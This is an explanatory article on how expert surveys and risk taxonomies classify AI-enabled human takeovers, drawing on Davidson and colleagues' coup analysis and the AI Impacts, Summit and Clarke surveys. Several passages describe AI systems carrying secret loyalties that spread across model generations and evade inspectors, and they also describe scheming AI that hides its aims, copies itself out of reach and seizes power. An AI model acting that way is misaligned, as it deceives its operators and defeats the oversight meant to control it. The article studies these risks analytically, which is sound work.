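# How surveys, forecasts and published risk estimates count AI-enabled human takeovers

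## What is an AI-enabled human takeover, and which risk category does it belong to?

An AI-enabled human takeover happens when one person or a small group uses AI systems that serve them to seize or entrench illegitimate and lasting control over a state or the world. It is also called an AI-enabled coup or a power grab. It differs from a misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control that no human intended them to have. People who estimate the dangers of AI usually either ask one question about all of them or give a separate number for each of a few categories. How a human takeover is counted depends on the wording, so two figures that look alike may not cover the same events.

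The definition builds on *AI-Enabled Coups* by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), which examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to stage a coup, including in an established democracy. They worry most about leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials using AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy. They use "coup" broadly, to include a president who hacks the army's robots, a company that builds a private drone force, and an elected leader who removes one check after another until the legislature can be dissolved without a fight. An autocrat could use the same methods to strengthen an existing hold on power, so the definition includes "entrench" as well as "seize".

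The word "illegitimate" in the definition separates a takeover from power concentration, a broader term for any large shift of political, military or economic power to a few people, lawful or not. A company that comes to dominate a market by selling better software has concentrated power without staging a takeover. The distinction can be blurry. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a head of state wins landslide elections with AI-crafted messaging, prosecutes opponents selectively, invokes emergency powers after faking a foreign cyberattack, and finally dissolves the legislature. Reasonable people could disagree about which of these steps was the takeover. The word "lasting" excludes a coup whose leaders lose power within a week. It comes from Davidson and colleagues' account of what might follow a coup, in which the leaders could use AI systems to preserve their rule indefinitely,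 and a coup in the country that leads in AI could grow into control of the rest of the world.

### What AI adds to an ordinary coup

Every ruler so far has needed soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and any of them can refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that this check disappears once AI can replace those people, because developers could make an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. They do not expect such a workforce by default, since lawmakers and the public would press for systems that follow the law. But a head of state who commands the armed forces could plausibly argue that military robots should obey the commander. Developers would also struggle to specify what a robot should do in a constitutional crisis, when two authorities disagree about what is legal, and a war scare would leave little time to work it out. In one of the scenarios, a military trains its robots to follow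 both the law and the head of state without clear guidance on which comes first. A plotter also would not need the whole army. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

An AI system can also have a hidden loyalty. It appears to serve its owner, say a defence ministry, while it works for somebody else, most likely an executive at the company that made it. Secret loyalty goes further than a backdoor, which changes a system's behaviour on a few chosen inputs, because the system pursues its real master's interests even in situations nobody planned for. Davidson and colleagues describe how a chief executive could spread such loyalty by instructing the company's internal AI systems to make the next generation loyal. That generation would do the same to its successors, and later generations would eventually design or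 run weapons. The ministry's inspectors would then be examining a product designed by AI systems that were already compromised. The researchers judged in 2025 that it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent system unnoticed, but they expected it to become easier as AI took over AI research. They leave open whether detection methods will keep up.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people have AI capabilities that nobody else can match. Rising costs or a government decision to centralise could leave only one or two leading AI projects, and an AI that improves itself could widen the leader's advantage. Executives or officials inside the project could then restrict the best systems to themselves, citing security. Davidson and colleagues roughly estimate how much labour this could give one person. They start from estimates that the largest AI company will have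 computing power of about 10²³ operations per second by 2030, and that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI gets as much out of each operation as a brain does, the company's computing power would equal between one million and ten billion human workers. Such a workforce could design and build weapons with no employee present to raise the alarm, or find a flaw shared by thousands of military drones.

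Exclusive access also increases the other two dangers. A president with a superhuman AI adviser can learn how to overcome opposition to deploying personally loyal robots. A chief executive with the best AI researchers can give AI systems hidden loyalties that auditors with weaker tools will miss.

### Where the usual categories come from

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described the prevailing division of AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse covers people using AI unethically, most clearly when they do so with malice, and accidents cover AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended. They thought this division left a good deal out, because both categories focus on the last link in the causal chain, the bad user or the faulty machine, rather than the pressures that led there. Their historical example is the European railways of 1914. On one reading of the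 origins of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation, so the railways helped to cause a catastrophe while running as designed.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered this structural view as a complement to misuse and accident, and it works better that way than as a third category, because an accident can have structural causes. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, for example, investigators found that engineers had switched off the emergency brake, partly under pressure to impress a new chief executive. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the structural categories as overlapping with misuse and accident. There is also a gap between misuse and accident, where one commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (x-risk is short for existential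 risk) placed catastrophes that come from negligence, which nobody intends but somebody could have prevented.

The categories nevertheless persisted, though some were renamed. For severe risks, "accident" often gave way to "misalignment", meaning that an AI system pursues aims other than the ones people meant to give it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses four categories: malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. It describes their causes as intentional, structural, accidental and internal, respectively. The paper puts concentration of power under malicious use, alongside bioterrorism, and calls it "top-down" misuse by governments and corporations, as opposed to "bottom-up" misuse by citizens. Yet the path it describes need not begin with malice. A government afraid of terrorists restricts AI to a trusted minority and surveils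 everyone else, and this overcorrection leads to a totalitarian regime. Malicious use also includes deliberately releasing rogue AIs, as when someone set up an agent called ChaosGPT in 2023 and instructed it to "destroy humanity". The paper classifies this case by the intention of the person who started it, although the outcome, had it worked, would have belonged under rogue AIs.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control, and systemic risks cover labour markets and human autonomy. No heading in the contents list refers to people seizing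 power, although Davidson and Hadshar both belonged to the writing group and one of the forewords mentions concentration of power among the wider impacts under review. A coup could arguably go under manipulation, cyberattacks or human autonomy. A coup carried out by obedient robots would not fit under "loss of control", the closest-sounding heading, because the report classes that as a malfunction and the robots would be working as intended.

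Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* defines misuse as any existential risk caused mainly by human decisions rather than by an AI acting against its operators. This includes AI-enabled totalitarianism. It also includes slow social decay and wars that begin through miscalculation, much of which Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call structural. Documents therefore differ on whether misuse requires bad intent. Below, "misuse" has the narrower sense of harm that people deliberately cause with AI systems that do what they are told.

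### Three tests behind one list

These labels classify risks by different criteria, so one scenario can fit several of them. "Misuse" depends on who intended the harm, "misalignment" on whether the AI obeyed, and "loss of control" and "concentration of power" on who is in charge at the end. "Structural" mostly covers the remaining cases, in which nobody intended harm and the AI worked properly.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, calls the existing ways of sorting such risks "fairly subjective" and proposes to describe each risk on seven separate dimensions. These include intent, competency (whether the model succeeds at something people do not want or fails at something they do) and entity (whether the risk comes from humans, from AI or from both together). Chin scores an AI-assisted biological or chemical attack as intentional,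 competent and human. This improves on a single list of categories because an event no longer has to fit under one label. But all seven dimensions describe how a harm arises and spreads, and none covers who rules afterwards.

Take the plainest sort of takeover, by a leader with an obedient robot army, and apply the tests one at a time.

Classified by intent, an AI-enabled human takeover is misuse, but only if the leader meant to take over. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible plotters start out seeking much more moderate amounts of power. A president who automates the civil service to save money, and discovers three years later that nobody can refuse an order, looks more like a case of structural risk.

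If alignment means obedience, an AI-enabled human takeover is not an alignment failure, because the AI systems carry out their orders. One commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argued that if AI systems conquered a country on someone's instructions and then handed over the power, alignment would seem to be working. By this standard, anyone who estimates only the risk of alignment failure should leave such a takeover out.

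If risks are grouped by who ends up in control, an AI-enabled human takeover belongs beside a misaligned AI takeover, because almost everyone loses their say over the future in both. Authors often call this outcome disempowerment, but they differ on whether rule by a few humans counts. Someone who takes "humanity" to mean the whole population will probably count it, while someone who takes it to mean the human species as opposed to AI will not, because a human is still in control.

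Hidden loyalties make the obedience test ambiguous. If an executive plants a secret loyalty in a system that a ministry buys, the system may deceive its operators and turn on them. To the ministry this looks like misalignment, but to the executive the system has followed instructions perfectly. Davidson and colleagues point out the close analogy with scheming, or deceptive alignment, in which training produces a hidden aim that nobody wanted. The behaviour could look the same from outside in both cases, and an investigator might not be able to find out whether a person put the aim there on purpose.

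### Five test cases

Five short scenarios make it possible to check what any given wording counts.

1. AI systems trained for ordinary office work conceal their aims, copy themselves beyond their developer's reach and seize power over the world's governments and armies. Nobody wanted this, and nobody can reverse it.
2. A head of state orders an obedient force of AI-controlled weapons to close the legislature and end elections. The weapons do as they are told, and the head of state stays in power for good.
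3. Executives at an AI company hide loyalties to themselves in systems that the government and the army then deploy. At a signal from the executives, the systems seize the state on their behalf.
4. A ruler takes power with the help of AI systems that seem loyal and that go on to run the new government. Before long the systems make every decision that matters, and the ruler is a figurehead.
5. A group uses AI to design a weapon that kills most people on Earth. The group seeks no rule over the survivors and gains none.

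| Case | Who intended the harm? | Did the AI obey? | Who ends up in control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI systems seize power | No human | No | AI systems |
| 2. Head of state ends elections | The head of state | Yes | The head of state |
| 3. Executives hide loyalties | The executives | Yes to the executives, no to the official users | The executives |
| 4. Ruler becomes a figurehead | The ruler intended the coup; no human intended what followed | Apparently, then no | AI systems |
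| 5. Weapon kills most people | The group | Yes | Nobody in particular |

Cases 2 and 3 are AI-enabled human takeovers. Case 1 is a misaligned AI takeover. Case 5 is misuse without a takeover, and resembles the bioterrorism that Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate with Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoping to bring about the end of the world.

Case 4 is a mixed takeover, in which people seize power through AI systems and the systems end up with some or all of the real control. Davidson and colleagues say that if developers unknowingly fail to align their systems, a plotter might use them for a coup that succeeds for a while, until the systems themselves take over. The commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a coup attempt would make an AI takeover much easier, because the plotter has to trust the AI to carry out the coup and cannot easily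 use other humans to keep it in check. If that is right, cases 2 and 4 could look identical on the day of the coup.

### Shares, totals and three ways to miscount

A set of categories is mutually exclusive when no event fits into more than one of them, and exhaustive when every event fits into at least one. A school's year groups are both. If the school instead sorts its pupils into footballers, musicians and chess players, some pupils are counted twice and others not at all, so adding up the three groups will not give the total number of pupils.

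Martin tries to get both properties with a tree of mostly yes-or-no questions. He first sets aside adversarial takeovers by unaligned AI, then asks whether humans go extinct and, separately, whether a permanent and stable social order curtails human potential. Such an order counts as totalitarianism if it is "superficially horrible and dystopian". Otherwise it goes into a category for futures that look pleasant but fall far short of what they could have been. The tree handles the test cases fairly well, though some are hard to place. Case 2 counts as totalitarianism if the regime spreads across the world and lasts, but is excluded if it stays within one country, because Martin is concerned only with existential catastrophe (human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential). A worldwide dictatorship that seems benign might end up in the pleasant category. Case 5 leaves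 survivors, and if they never recover, the tree read literally has no branch for that outcome.

Sources also report both conditional shares and overall probabilities, which are easy to confuse. If a mechanic says that the battery is to blame 60 percent of the time when a car like yours fails to start, that is a conditional share, because it applies only when the car has failed to start. If that happens on one morning in fifty, the overall probability of a battery failure tomorrow is 1.2 percent, not 60 percent. A cause's share can also change when its overall probability does not. If the manufacturer fixes a faulty starter motor, the battery's share of breakdowns goes up even though the battery is no worse than before. In the same way, the share of AI catastrophes that experts assign to human takeover could rise simply because they had become less worried about misalignment.

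Double-counting happens when someone adds two category figures that both include the same event. Case 3 could easily be double-counted. One estimator, thinking about the executives, might include it in a figure for misuse, while another, thinking about the deceived ministry, might include it in a figure for loss of control. Each figure is defensible, but their sum is too high because it includes Case 3 twice.

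Omission occurs when the event fits none of the categories or falls outside the question's definition. An office travel survey that lists only car, bus and train will record no cyclists, even if many staff cycle to work. Similarly, a list made up of "AI seizes power", "terrorists use AI" and "AI starts a war" has no category for the head of state in case 2. Many lists end with "other", which includes the event but hides its share of the total. A definition can also exclude the event, most simply through a death threshold, which counts an event only if a stated share of humanity dies. Case 5 easily meets such a threshold, but case 2 may involve no deaths. Chin uses a looser definition of catastrophe that requires either several million deaths or severe disruption to the global social and political order, and a coup in a major power could plausibly qualify as such a disruption.

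Absorption means that a figure includes AI-enabled human takeover without labelling it, while readers take the figure to be about something else, usually misalignment. For example, someone asked for the chance that "AI takes over" may picture armed drones in the streets without considering whose orders the drones are following. Their answer then covers cases 2, 3 and 4 as well as case 1. Anyone who quotes it as the risk of misaligned AI overstates the respondent's estimate of that risk, and the figure looks high beside estimates that leave the other cases out.

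## What do surveys that ask for one overall probability count?

The simplest way to learn how much danger experts see in AI is to ask for one probability that covers every route to disaster. Respondents then don't have to decide whether a coup with robot soldiers is misuse or misalignment, and nobody can count it twice by adding overlapping categories. But the answers depend on how each respondent pictures the disaster. If one imagines rogue machines and another imagines a dictator with obedient ones, they may both answer 5%, and both answers go into the same average.

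### The AI Impacts survey

The best-known survey of this kind comes from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. In October 2023 the researchers emailed everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) released the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2025.

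Respondents were first asked to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%.

At the end of the survey, each respondent also answered one of three more direct questions, assigned at random. All three asked for the probability that something would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed only in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit.

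| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances" | "Within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers.

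*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the survey's 2016 round, in which only the "extremely bad" option mentioned extinction. The median probability for that option was also 5%. AI Impacts added the questions about AI advances and about control in 2022, and the 100-year version in 2023.

Grace and colleagues think the similar medians might mean that most people who put probability on "extremely bad" had extinction or disempowerment in mind. The means fit this less well, at 9% for "extremely bad" and 14.4% to 19.4% for the direct questions. Nearly everyone answered both kinds of question, and "extremely bad" ought to be the broader category. Respondents also estimated it on the assumption that high-level machine intelligence arrives, which should if anything raise the figure. Perhaps some respondents do not regard every loss of human power as extremely bad. The format probably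 matters too, since dividing 100% among five outcomes differs from estimating one of them alone. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for the question about AI advances rose from 15.7% to 16.2%.

### A narrower event with a higher median

The question about human inability to control AI produced the 10% median. This seems inconsistent with the lower median for the question about "future AI advances", because any catastrophe caused by human inability to control advanced AI is also caused by AI advances and so cannot be more likely. The question about "future AI advances" also covers other events, such as a group using an obedient AI to design a plague that kills everyone.

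No respondent saw more than one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves by giving 5% to the broad event and 10% to the narrow one. Suppose half the staff of an office estimate the chance that they will be late tomorrow, and the other half estimate the chance that traffic will make them late. The second group could well give higher numbers, because the question reminded them of a reason for being late. The phrase "human inability to control" may have had the same effect on AI researchers. Some respondents may also have thought they were being asked how likely extinction is if humans cannot control AI, which would naturally get a higher answer. The published results are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

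The doubling of the median makes the difference look bigger than it is, because people like round numbers and few choose anything between 5% and 10%. Grace and colleagues report that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents answered at least 10%, depending on the question. The 51.4%, about 340 of 661 people, must be for the control question, because at least half the group answers 5% or less when the median is 5%. If about ten of those 340 people had answered below 10% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%.

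Still, the difference is probably real. The means differ in the same direction, and given the spread of answers that Grace and colleagues report, chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than 1% of the time. The 2022 round had the same pattern in much smaller groups, with medians of 5% and 10% and means of 15.7% and 20.5%.

The answers to these two questions don't yield a usable figure for human takeover. The question about AI advances includes misuse and perhaps human takeover, while the question about control mostly leaves them out, so subtracting the second figure from the first should give the risk from AI that does what people tell it. But the result is minus 5 percentage points using the medians and minus 3.2 using the means, and a probability can't be negative. A sensible estimate would require the same people to answer both questions, and it would still combine the risks from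 dictators, terrorists and wars.

AI Impacts draws a more modest conclusion from the three versions in its October 2025 *FAQ*, which is that the median researcher puts the overall risk at 5% or more. It reasons that someone who gives 5% to a catastrophe within a century, or to one with a particular cause, must give at least 5% to a catastrophe of any kind at any time. This works as a lower limit, but the same reasoning applied to the control question implies that about half of all researchers put the overall risk at 10% or more, even though the people asked directly about AI advances gave lower estimates.

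### Does one ruler disempower the human species?

Two test cases from the previous section meet the definition only if the takeover spreads to the rest of the world. In case 2, a head of state orders obedient AI weapons to close the legislature and then rules permanently. In case 3, company executives seize a state through hidden loyalties. As described, each takeover happens in one country, so most of the human species keeps whatever power it had.

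If the takeover does spread, whether it counts depends on whether "the human species" means everyone alive or humans as opposed to AI. On the second reading it would not count, because humans would still be in control, much as a country under a home-grown dictator is still independent even though its citizens have lost their say in how it is run. The word "species" makes this reading seem more natural than "most people" would have, but it does not rule out the first.

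The words "similarly permanent and severe" also require the loss of power to be comparable to extinction. A worldwide tyranny that starves and tortures its subjects might seem comparable, but a worldwide autocracy that keeps people healthy and mostly leaves them alone might not, even if nobody could ever remove it. AI Impacts explains that it included scenarios other than extinction that are "effectively the end of humanity" even if some people survive, a description that is hard to apply to a comfortable dictatorship.

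Whether respondents count case 2 also depends on what they take "causing" to mean. In that case the AI advances made the coup possible, but a person decided on it. Some respondents would say that AI caused the disaster, and others would blame the head of state.

| Case | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | "Future AI advances" | "Human inability to control" AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI systems seize power | Yes | Yes | Yes |
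| 2. Head of state ends elections | Probably, if the rule spreads worldwide | Only if it spreads worldwide and "species" means most people | Probably not, because the AI obeys |
| 3. Executives hide loyalties | As in case 2 | As in case 2 | Unclear, because the executives control the AI and the government does not |
| 4. Ruler becomes a figurehead | Probably, if it spreads worldwide | Yes, if it spreads worldwide | Yes, if it spreads worldwide |
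| 5. Weapon kills most people | Yes | Only if the survivors never recover | Probably not, because the AI obeys |

"Extremely bad" is the vaguest wording in the survey and the one that most easily includes human takeover, because it does not depend on who ends up in power. Respondents must still decide whether a dictatorship belongs in the same category as extinction.

AI Impacts acknowledges much of this problem. It says it is unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and suspects the share may be low because some respondents wrote about other risks in their comments. It adds that "extinction" might bring different causes to mind from "permanent and severe human disempowerment". This last point matters most for human takeover, because a person trying to imagine how AI could kill everyone might think of a virus or a rogue system and never consider political causes.

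There is little other evidence about what respondents imagine. Only 21% of the AI experts surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like power and self-preservation. This idea is a standard argument for expecting case 1. If AI Impacts' respondents were similar, many gave a probability of disempowerment without that argument in mind.

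AI Impacts also asked some respondents how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. They rated "take actions to attain power" the least likely, and it was the only trait with a median below 50%. A person can think power-seeking AI unlikely and still find it likely enough to account for all of a 5% risk, so this result doesn't show that these researchers were worried about something other than AI systems seizing control.

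### How the 5% becomes a figure about rogue AI

Readers tend to decide for themselves what the overall probability covers. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reported a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". No question in the survey had that wording. The only question that mentioned control had a median of 10%, and all three of the direct questions included disempowerment as well as extinction. Gizmodo therefore attributed to uncontrollable AI any probability that respondents had assigned to dictators or engineered plagues.

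AI Impacts also condenses the results, but more carefully. Its summary gives a median of at least 5% for "human extinction or similar" from advanced AI, and explains that this covers four questions. "Or similar" is accurate, but headlines are more likely to drop it than any other part. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* instead uses a broader description, saying that the survey measures "catastrophic outcomes". That phrase would include a coup in a major power, which most respondents to the original questions would have had to leave out.

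### Concern about authoritarian rulers

The AI Impacts survey covers authoritarian government in a separate set of questions. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern from 73%, as did AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Only the spread of false information, at 86%, and the manipulation of public opinion, at 79%, ranked higher.

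These answers cannot be turned into probabilities. Grace and colleagues note that a scenario might seem concerning because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both, and that the results do not show which. A respondent could be extremely concerned about authoritarian control because it is already happening, while thinking a permanent world dictatorship very unlikely.

The scenario is also only partly about takeover. An autocrat who uses facial recognition to arrest protesters fits it, but may lose power the following year. The executives in case 3 do not fit it until their coup succeeds and they become rulers with a population to control. So the 73% shows that AI researchers take the political uses of AI seriously, but not how many of them included a human takeover when they answered the questions about disempowerment.

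### Do the questions inflate extreme outcomes?

Some critics think the extinction figures are too high because of how AI Impacts asked for them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and later regretted it. Van Erven objects that the survey raises human extinction without specifying a mechanism or making clear what the AI could do or when, and thinks such vague scenarios distract from more urgent problems. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk, and that at least one survey should ask them.

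Van Erven is right that the questions don't specify a mechanism, so nobody can tell whether the figures include human takeover. It is less clear that this vagueness raised the estimates. The control question came closest to naming a mechanism, and its answers were higher. Adding a 100-year limit lowered the mean only from 16.2% to 14.4%.

A related criticism is that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts offers good evidence against this. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95% of people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines still gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, which cannot be due to people with a strong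 prior interest in the subject.

Respondents who answer 5% may not believe that the risk is 5%. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI in two ways. Answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when people first saw examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts doubts that this effect applies to its own survey. It argues that a researcher who believed in a one-in-a-million risk and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave much higher numbers, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny risk. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, but if the effect applied, their greater exposure to other unlikely dangers should have lowered their estimates.

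These replies are reasonable, but mentioning extinction may still have influenced the answers. AI Impacts argues that the result is robust because four differently worded questions all gave medians of 5% or 10%. All four contain the words "human extinction", so their agreement cannot show what researchers would have said if the questions hadn't mentioned it.

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The answers did not centre on existential threat. AI Impacts points out that only 4% of the people contacted for that survey responded, compared with 15% for its own. The two results are compatible in any case, because a researcher can believe that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still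 worry most about misinformation, which they see every day. People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, so they could easily leave out an unlikely coup even if they would give it a substantial probability when asked about it.

AI Impacts has since run the survey again. Its announcement of the 2024 results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, sums up the researchers' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", but gives no probability for extinction or disempowerment. AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical between rounds to track changes, so the ambiguity about human rulers remains.

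### The 2026 Summit survey

People who study these risks for a living disagree about what disempowerment means. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk, asked the people due to attend, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The 59 people who agreed to have their answers published gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people answered 70% or more.

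The question did not mention AI, so a nuclear war or a natural pandemic would count if it was bad enough. One respondent thought most of the danger came from the after-effects of technological progress, and gave nuclear war following a collapse of civilisation as an example. The organisers also left out "severe" and "of the human species". Their phrase, "permanent human disempowerment", is looser, and a worldwide dictatorship fits it slightly better.

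Respondents' comments show that they read "disempowerment" in several incompatible ways. One would not apply the term to a future in which "reflected human preferences" still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. A dictator's preferences are human preferences, so that person's estimate would probably exclude a human takeover. Another took the term to mean that humanity had lost control and that few or none of its values had survived. That reading excludes a future in which people deliberately hand power to AI successors that share many human values. Whether it includes a dictatorship depends on how far the dictator's values count as humanity's.

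Another respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. This respondent must have meant something different by disempowerment than the one who required human values to be lost. Yet another found the term hard to define and wondered how much control most people have over their own time even today. If disempowerment means losing that kind of control, a dictatorship would count, though it might be hard to say what had changed for someone who already had little.

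In the published comments on this question, no respondent said whether rule by a few humans counts. This is surprising because the same people had a lot to say about human takeover when the organisers asked where the field's resources should go. Respondents rated each area from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover had the strongest support, with a mean of +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more effort on it. The mean for misaligned AI takeover was −0.14. It was negative almost entirely because of people who did not expect AI capable of automating more than 90% of jobs until after 2032.

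These respondents were judging how to change the current allocation, so their answers don't show that they consider human takeover more likely than misaligned takeover. A smaller risk can deserve the next grant if hardly anyone is working on it. One respondent said that their answers mainly reflected which problems seemed most neglected. Another rated human takeover highly partly because it might be easier to explain to politicians and the public. The organisers also found broad agreement in attendees' memos for the event that risks from aligned AI could be as important as the alignment problem. But nobody asked for separate probabilities, so the 25% cannot be divided between the two kinds of takeover.

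One critic had a simpler reason for finding the low score for misaligned takeover unsurprising. Some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, so that more money for one area meant less for another. Others may have wanted the whole field to grow and given every area a higher score. If so, the average combines answers to two different questions.

The same critic's more serious objection was that the organisers had invited people who largely shared one outlook, centred on the effective altruism movement and the research offices close to it. The critic guessed that this group represents about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Prominent members of the group had also argued for more work on human takeover in widely read memos, which the organisers had put on the reading list. The critic argued that polling these people and then reporting that leaders of the field agree would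 mostly amplify views that were already prominent.

An organiser agreed that the group was selected in this way, as might be expected at an event about existential risk. The organiser also confirmed that some people took the survey after seeing the agenda and the memos, but thought this influenced the results less than the critic suggested. The event team chose which memos to highlight at the start, but soon began ranking them by attendees' votes. Memos about the risks of aligned AI did very well, while some of the team's early choices did less well. Many attendees had probably thought about these questions long before the event, and many had probably answered the survey before reading anything, although the organiser did not have full data on this.

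A second critic said the organiser had missed the point about selection, because several other groups, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers, also care about existential risk but think about it differently. An attendee estimated that about half of the groups the critic listed were decently represented. Somebody else pointed out that people who doubt the dangers of advanced AI rarely become AI safety leaders, which would raise the 25% as well as affect the views on resources.

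The organiser's point about voting is weaker than it looks, because guests would be expected to vote for memos about human takeover if they were chosen partly for already taking it seriously. The timing of the answers is better evidence. If people who responded before the memos appeared gave human takeover as much weight as those who responded afterwards, the memos could not have caused that emphasis, although the selection of guests still might have.

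## Where does human takeover go when experts divide the risk into categories?

Researchers can find out how much of an overall risk estimate is for human takeover by asking about each danger separately. They did this in surveys in 2020, 2021 and 2025, but none had a category for people who seize power with obedient AI. Respondents who worried about that had to put it under a heading meant for something else or leave it out.

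### Five scenarios and "other"

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports a survey sent in August 2020 to 135 people who worked on AI safety and governance, of whom 75 (56%) replied. Respondents were asked to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened. They then estimated how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or something else, had occurred, so their answers are conditional shares.

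| Option | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI system hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world | |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and humans die out or lose all influence over the future | |
| "What failure looks like", part 1 | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence | Cases where either of the scenarios above also occurs |
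| War | People cause the catastrophe deliberately in a war that AI made worse, and it would not have happened without AI | |
| Misuse | One or more actors intentionally misuse AI | Misuse in a war that would not have happened without AI |
| Other | Anything else | |

The first scenario takes its name from a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and "What failure looks like" is an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. All three scenarios involve misaligned AI.

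None of the five scenarios stood out. Each had a median share between 10% and 12.5% and a mean between 15% and 18%. "Other" had a median of 20% and a mean of 25%.

The median respondent put 50% on the three misalignment scenarios together, more than the sum of the three scenarios' medians. This can happen when people favour different scenarios. If three respondents each put 60% on a different misalignment scenario and 5% on each of the other two, the median for each scenario is 5%, yet every respondent has put 70% on misalignment.

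Averages are easier to compare because they add up. On average, respondents put 49% on the three misalignment scenarios, 26% on war and misuse together, and 25% on "other". The 26% is lower than the separate means for war and misuse would suggest, probably because respondents could skip scenarios. Catastrophes that people cause deliberately therefore got roughly half as much weight as misalignment. Human takeover falls under that 26% or "other", unless respondents counted it under misalignment.

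### Misuse, war or neither

The survey's definition of an existential catastrophe can include a dictatorship. A catastrophe counted as "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. The definition expressly included futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. A permanent world dictatorship fits this description even if it is fairly mild, whether a human or a machine is in charge. A dictatorship confined to one country would not, unless it ruined the prospects of everyone else. AI Impacts' phrase about disempowerment of "the human species" is much less clear about whether a dictatorship run by a human counts.

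The definition may be too broad in other ways. A commenter pointed out that it seems to cover a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AI would have prevented if one had existed. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so in the instructions. One respondent remembered being unsure about this. If only some respondents included catastrophes caused by a lack of AI, the group was dividing up different totals, and a 10% share for misuse did not mean the same thing to all of them.

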